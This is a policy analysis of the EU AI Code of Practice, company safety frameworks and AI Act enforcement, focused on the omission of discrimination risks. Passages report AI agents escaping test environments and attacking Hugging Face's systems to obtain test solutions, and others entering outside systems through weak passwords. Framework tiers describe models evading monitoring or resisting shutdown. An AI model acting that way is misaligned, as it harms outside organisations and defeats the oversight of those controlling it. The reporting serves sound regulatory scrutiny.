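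When the Code came out, it was unclear whether a company could sign only some of its chapters. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, thought that requiring full adoption would avoid fragmentation but might discourage companies from signing. Two weeks later xAI announced that it would sign only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's* (2025). The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that xAI accepted that part of the Code promotes AI safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". xAI therefore has the same systemic-risk commitments as a full signatory. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties under Article 55 but must prove compliance in another way.

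### What five companies cover

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the framework the company wrote for the Code. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The delay may have carried little risk, because the Commission had promised that for a year the AI Office would treat signatories' shortcomings as good-faith mistakes.

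Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and lists the risks the framework covers on its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, explains that the company sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

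For xAI and Meta, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares their frameworks from the summer of 2025 with the Code.

| Provider and document | Four specified risks | Other risk areas | Fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | All four; tiers for three, an "exploratory" approach to manipulation | None | Not mentioned, so no thresholds, tests or mitigations |
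| Anthropic, December 2025 | All four by July 2026, with tiers | AI sabotage, listed with loss of control | The company assesses discrimination separately |
| Google, April 2026 | All four; loss of control comes under misalignment | Automated AI research, which the Code includes in loss of control | Not among the risk areas for which Google sets capability levels |
| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons, cyber offence and loss of control; deception of users as a model tendency | None | None in the Future of Life Institute's comparison |
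| Meta, July 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical and biological weapons | None | None in the Future of Life Institute's comparison |

None of the five frameworks appears to treat discrimination or privacy as a systemic risk in its own right. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, whose public summary lists all the risks it addresses. It is weaker for xAI and Meta because it comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks and may have paid little attention to anything else in their frameworks.

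Some threats to rights could still fall under the category of harmful manipulation. OpenAI's definition includes election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes, but it leaves out the references to fundamental rights and protected characteristics that appear in the Code's definition.

### Reasons for leaving rights out

OpenAI does not explain why it leaves out rights risks. One possible reason is its definition of systemic risk, which covers foreseeable and material risks of "severe harm", including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident.

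These figures match the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). OpenAI wrote one document for both the California and EU laws and uses "systemic" for the risks covered by either, including those California calls "catastrophic."

The hiring case fits this definition badly. If each of the 10,000 applicants whom the biased model wrongly rejects in a year lost $20,000 in pay, the losses would total $200 million a year and take five years to reach $1 billion. They would also come from thousands of separate decisions, and lost pay may not count as a property loss. Because the definition uses the word "including", it could cover other kinds of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no example involving discrimination.

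A framework can combine the two laws without omitting fundamental rights. A sample framework by the research organisation METR (2025) draws on both the Code and California's law, and mentions fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk. A company that started from this sample would at least have had to decide what to do about them.

Meta comes closer to giving a reason for what it leaves out. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta includes a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and irreparable. Hiring bias would probably not count as new, just as it does not count as "specific" under the narrow reading of the AI Act. The requirement that harm be irreparable would exclude even more risks, since a company can correct a biased model and compensate some of its victims.

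Anthropic gave a partial explanation in 2023. In a footnote to the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, it put broader societal processes out of scope. Discrimination that builds up over thousands of hiring decisions is arguably such a process. But the footnote predates the Code and explains the limits of a voluntary policy, so it is not a judgement that discrimination falls outside the EU's legal category.

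### What changed after the Code

Harmful manipulation offers a useful comparison, because the Code made it mandatory and companies had reasons to leave it out.

In May 2025 Anthropic considered highly persuasive models but concluded that this capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments", as the Future of Life Institute's comparison shows. By July 2026 its compliance framework covered manipulation. In September 2025, two months after the final Code was published, Google added both manipulation and the risk that a model might resist shutdown, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). OpenAI's main safety policy of April 2025, the Preparedness Framework, tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2026 document for regulators added manipulation.

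The Code is a plausible cause of all three changes. California's law is a less likely cause because its definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation. Anthropic's December 2025 post about that law listed the other three specified risks but not manipulation. Either the company added manipulation to its framework later or the post's list was incomplete. Google's decision may also have come from its own research, and the timing alone does not show what caused the changes.

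Legal requirements also seem to have lowered OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The threshold in the Preparedness Framework is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer document's is 50 deaths or $1 billion. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would meet only the newer threshold.

Companies therefore changed their frameworks when a law or code was specific, even about a risk they considered poorly understood. None of the three made a similar public change for discrimination. Hacker and colleagues had warned that, because the specified risks left out fundamental rights, providers might not consider discrimination in practice. The public frameworks give good reason for that concern, although they do not show what companies considered and rejected in private.

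### OpenAI on loss of control, privacy and discrimination

OpenAI devotes a full page to loss of control. It lists possible causes, such as deception and self-improvement, and sets three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** The model can reliably complete complex tasks, but not as well as an expert. It deceives people only in narrow situations that testers have set up for the purpose.
- **Tier 2:** The model works roughly as well as an expert on long, complex tasks. It can reliably avoid detection in several kinds of test, including when people monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.
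- **Tier 3:** The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of harm. If a model shows a dangerous ability once, the company treats that result as a minimum estimate of the ability, because users may find better ways to elicit it. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule this out. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI says it will not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced the risk.

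Privacy comes up only in OpenAI's description of its security programme, which protects model weights (the learned values that make up a model), training data and customer data from theft or misuse. Such a programme might stop a hacker from copying users' conversations, but it would not stop someone from using a model to identify an anonymous whistleblower from her writing style, since that would not require breaking into OpenAI's systems.

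OpenAI's document has no entry for discrimination. For the hiring model, a comparable entry could describe paired CV tests, set a maximum gap between groups, and state what the company would do if a model exceeded it. The document doesn't commit the company to any of these steps.

OpenAI gives more detail on loss of control, but that does not mean it has solved the problem. It calls these tiers exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement. A model that could evade monitoring might also evade the tests meant to place it in Tier 2. Still, an outsider can compare a new model with the published tiers and question OpenAI's decision, but cannot do the same for discrimination.

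OpenAI's treatment of manipulation may also fall short of the Code, which requires risk tiers for all four specified risks. The company says it is still developing a way to assess manipulation and prefers to monitor models after release, because influence operations are easier to see in real use. The same argument would apply to hiring bias, whose effects depend on how employers use a model's scores. OpenAI does refer to a manipulation "risk tier" that may change, so the version of the framework it sends to the AI Office might contain one.

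### Independent comparisons

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, and adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

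A company that copied the best practices from across the group would score 54%. Other companies had already made many of the commitments that low scorers lacked, so the difficulty of the subject cannot fully explain the low scores. The researchers assessed companies' written commitments, not whether companies kept them. They also acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement.

Most of the 12 companies assessed scored close to zero for commitments to find previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. A developer that decided to assess discrimination would therefore have few examples to follow when setting a limit.

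A better search for unknown risks would not necessarily help the rejected applicants, because discrimination is already well known and most companies look only for further catastrophic risks. Meta, for example, holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and Google promises to look for other areas in which "severe risks" may arise. A participant who brought sound evidence of hiring bias to Meta's workshop could still be told that it was out of scope.

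Safeguards against loss of control were also weak. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described research they hoped to do. The mandatory list may therefore have made companies write about loss of control before they knew how to prevent it. Requiring this is still useful if it leads them to admit what they cannot yet do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that frameworks cover only some areas of risk and rarely set numerical limits, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. It adds that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their own frameworks, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

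An earlier comparison, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), collected excerpts from company documents for each safety measure in the Code's third draft. It appeared the day after the final Code, so it could not show how companies responded to the final version.

These comparisons mostly cover how companies manage catastrophic risk. They do not measure how well companies protect fundamental rights, and a company could reach SaferAI's 54% without testing for discrimination.

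### Who inside a company owns a rights risk

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the Code's rules on assigning responsibility for systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it (ownership), supporting and monitoring that work, and checking it (assurance). The signatory must describe this arrangement in its framework.

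Under Measure 8.1, a senior manager should have to take responsibility for discrimination only if the developer of the hiring model decides that it is a systemic risk. If not, the people responsible for systemic risk would still be responsible for the search that led to this decision, but that is a much smaller task than reducing the bias.

OpenAI makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU. OpenAI's public list of risks has no separate entry for fundamental rights, so the board could fully carry out this role without seeing any figures on discrimination.

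### What the public does not see

The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports without the redactions they may make for the public. Since model reports must cover the search for rights risks, OpenAI may have told the AI Office why it rejected discrimination as a systemic risk, or may even have assessed that risk, without publishing either. Its public silence is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can hold it to than of what it did.

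Companies also address rights outside their safety frameworks. Anthropic says it studies "societal impacts like representation and discrimination", as well as child safety and elections, and it publishes research on discriminatory outputs. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how it acts against child sexual abuse material and other illegal content. Google DeepMind presents its framework as part of a wider set of responsibility practices. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) points to the company's system cards, which report test results for new models, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

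This work could protect people well, and a bias test is just as accurate in a system card as in the framework. But the framework is where a company commits itself to limits, safety margins and conditions for release. Suppose the hiring model's developer publishes a study showing that the model scores applicants with foreign names two points lower. Unless the developer also treats discrimination as a systemic risk, the Code does not require it to decide before release whether two points is too much.

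## What enforcement has shown since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Its AI Office can now ask developers why their safety frameworks leave out fundamental rights. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Office can request information and documents, test models, and require developers to correct failings or reduce risks. The Commission can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

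### Testing a model, and who can complain about one

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for testing models. The European Commission can demand access to the source code, the model weights and the servers that host the model, including every level of access the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. For the hiring model, evaluators could compare thousands of paired CVs without going through any vendor's software.

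The Commission can appoint outside experts to run these tests. It must consider whether they have had contracts with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. It usually selects them through a call for candidates but can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. The panel's 60 members can therefore test models as well as alert the AI Office to systemic risks. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, who chaired a group that wrote the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

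In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Fundamental rights should count as such an interest, but bias that builds up over months will rarely look urgent. Urgency would be much easier to show for an escaped model.

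Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its provider. One possible ground, according to Mondaq, is failure to mitigate systemic risk. If one of the thousand vendors found the bias in the hiring model, it could send its test results to the Office. The developer might answer that discrimination is not a systemic risk, and officials would then have to decide whether the law treats it as one.

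The Office may not use its stronger powers often. The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers "a first tool of choice" for checking compliance. Staff numbers are also a constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A team of 36 cannot examine every risk of every advanced model, so it has to choose which risks and models to examine.

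### The official list and the first requests

When the powers took effect, the Commission announced that providers of the most advanced models must address "risks of large-scale harm". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* and The Brussels Times report the same five examples from the announcement. Four are the Code's specified risks, and the fifth is "threats to fundamental rights".

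As reported, the list does not describe rights risks as optional or restrict them to harms that only frontier models can cause. An announcement cannot change the Act or the Code, but after this one the AI Office would find it awkward to argue that threats to rights fall outside the category.

The steps that the Commission has made public since then, and one from earlier in the year, follow a different pattern:

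| Date in 2026 | Law | Who had to answer | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Digital Services Act | X | Sexualised images made with Grok |
| Late August | AI Act | About 10 developers of the most advanced models | Security, external evaluation and monitoring after release |
| Late August | AI Act | About 20 AI companies | Copyright and training data |
| 6 November | AI Act | OpenAI and Anthropic | AI agents that left their test environments |
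| 2 December | Digital Services Act | Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |

The August figures come from Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, quoted in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman gave "more than 30" as the total for both subjects. Virkkunen's two groups add up to roughly that total, so Mondaq probably applied it to the copyright group by mistake.

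The AI Office most likely sent the requests on 24 August. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and his firm represents AI providers in dealings with the Office. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak reported the requests on 26 August. The mistake may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post on the weekend of 29 August, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions. The letters would settle the date, but the Commission has not published them.

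The letters' legal form is less certain. Mätzler reports the title "Simple request for information", which suggests that the Commission had not adopted a formal decision. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about an AI *system*, though any answer it gives must be accurate, but providers of general-purpose AI *models* risk a fine if they ignore a request. The developers may therefore not have been free to ignore these letters, even though they were titled "simple". Virkkunen told reporters that all the developers replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

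### Did anyone ask about fundamental rights?

No public description of the requests mentions discrimination, privacy or freedom of expression. The copyright questions concern a separate duty that also applies to ordinary general-purpose models, so they are not evidence of how the Office understands systemic risk, even though Article 17 of the Charter protects intellectual property as a fundamental right.

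The public evidence does not show whether the Office examined how companies searched for threats to rights. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, and those questions could have covered this search. The Office may also have had no need to ask, because signatories of the Code must describe the search in their model reports. The public record is therefore better evidence of which subjects the Commission wanted to be seen pursuing than of everything it examined.

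Virkkunen's remarks fit the same pattern. In October she said current risks were mainly in cybersecurity and warned of biological weapons and terrorists in the future, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Journalists were asking her about hacking, so her answers are weak evidence of her wider priorities.

Some of the Commission's work on rights under the AI Act is about particular uses of AI. In November it asked for comments on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain users of high-risk systems must complete from 2 December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office developed the template with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template may help a public employer that uses the biased hiring tool, but it does not require the model's developer to test anything.

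Rights advocates now have an official position from which to press the point. On 16 November, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents outside interests, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs. She co-wrote one of the objections to the third draft of the Code. At the same meeting, the AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Uuk's summary does not mention discrimination.

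### The agents that left their test environments

The summer's incidents help explain the emphasis on security. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, an agent used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet from its test environment. Agents then attacked Hugging Face's systems to find the solutions to the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents took part.

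Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. The models got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points.

These incidents come close to the Code's definition of loss of control, because the developers had not meant the agents to attack outside organisations. They do not show that the developers were unable to shut the models down, and the damage was far from catastrophic. But they weaken Hugging Face's argument in the earlier dispute over the risk list that the chosen risks were "remote and speculative", because one of the incidents affected its own servers less than two years later.

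Virkkunen discussed the incidents with the Scientific Panel on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico. The following week she confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. She was probably identifying two of the companies that received the August letters, because the subjects she named were the same three as in August: security, external evaluation and monitoring. Some outlets presented the requests as a new investigation. A request for information is only a preliminary step, and by mid-October the Commission had not found a breach.

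On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on companies to report. The weakness would be worse for discrimination, because a rejected applicant has no reason to suspect a fault in a model she never used, while a hacked company may notice an intruder.

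### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the dispute. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

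That interpretation would partly close the gap for models that a company uses only internally, but the wording gives it little support. The exemption ends when a company puts a model on the market, and it does not mention accidental effects. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but Article 3(57) describes such testing as something a company does on purpose to gather data. An attack on a working company takes place in the real world, but OpenAI did not intend to gather data at Hugging Face.

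Under the official's reading, the Act applies only once a model has escaped, so the AI Office could not use it to make a company improve its containment beforehand. Prevention would depend on the company's own care and any commitments it made under the Code.

The defence is much weaker for a model already on sale when the incident happened, because its provider clearly had duties under Article 55. So the answer to the Office's question about which models were involved could determine how far it can take enforcement.

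In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders for full enforcement. As Uuk summarises their open letter, they want the Commission to be ready to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market, and able to verify developers' claims about their computing power and test results. In the 2025 letter to Virkkunen, The Future Society and Pour Demain had defended the inclusion of rights risks, but the new letter, in Uuk's summary, is about cyberattacks and loss of control. Checking developers' test results would be just as useful for assessing bias.

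### Grok and the choice of law

The Commission's clearest action on an AI threat to fundamental rights came under the Digital Services Act. Shortly before Christmas 2025, X added a button that let users edit any image on the platform with Grok, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Some people used it to undress women and children in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

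In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over these images, to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service. Opening an investigation does not establish a breach, and Vergnolle still treated the case as unresolved on 3 December.

Vergnolle's own analysis suggests that X has a difficult case to make. X had published three yearly risk reports, and none of them assessed Grok. One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as low risk. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok's three variants. She concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, which would mean that X had to include it in its risk assessments.

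X's omission resembles an AI developer's decision that discrimination is not a systemic risk. In both cases the company limits what it will assess before it measures anything. X's choice is harder to defend because Article 34 of the Digital Services Act lists illegal content, minors and gender-based violence. The developer can argue that a harm is not "specific" to advanced capabilities, a condition that the Digital Services Act does not contain.

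That condition is one likely reason platform law was the better tool. Simpler software can also make fake nude images, so under the narrow reading of the AI Act they would not count as a systemic risk. Another reason was that the AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August. The images were also spreading on a platform the Commission already supervised. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, but sexual images are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

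Parliament and the member states responded to the scandal by adding a ban to the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal in the EU to sell or use AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the ceiling for failing to assess a systemic risk. Victims can also go to court themselves. On the same day, the Commission asked the app stores, Google Search and Meta whether they had assessed the risk that such apps fuel gender-based violence.

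Lawmakers therefore wrote, passed and began to apply a new prohibition while the investigation under the existing law was still open. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing the old ones vigorously. The Commission generally answers complaints about its pace by saying that its decisions must survive in court, inSüdthüringen reports. A ban is at least easier to enforce, because officials do not have to prove that the harm is systemic. But a ban works best for software that nobody should make. Recruitment software is lawful and the hiring model's bias is unintended, so lawmakers could not solve that problem by banning the product.

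### Who supervises a chatbot inside a platform

The AI Office can now also examine Grok under the AI Act. It supervises AI systems built into very large platforms and systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and Grok on X probably qualifies on both grounds. Mondaq reports that for such systems the Office can request information, interview people and inspect a provider's premises. These powers cover the ban on intimate images and the duty to label deepfakes, but the platform's assessment under the Digital Services Act normally comes first.

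The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August, so OpenAI's first risk assessment for the service has to cover fundamental rights, even though the company's public framework for its models does not mention them. Officials will then be able to compare what OpenAI tells them about the same technology under two laws, provided the company agrees to let them share the information.

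The hiring case gets no such joint supervision. The AI Office supervises the model, but national authorities will supervise the vendors' tools once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, because the tools are not part of a very large platform and the vendors did not develop the model. An authority in one country might find that a tool gives lower scores to applicants with foreign names without knowing that hundreds of other tools do the same. The Office could see that the tools share a model, but it has no duty to test the model for bias.
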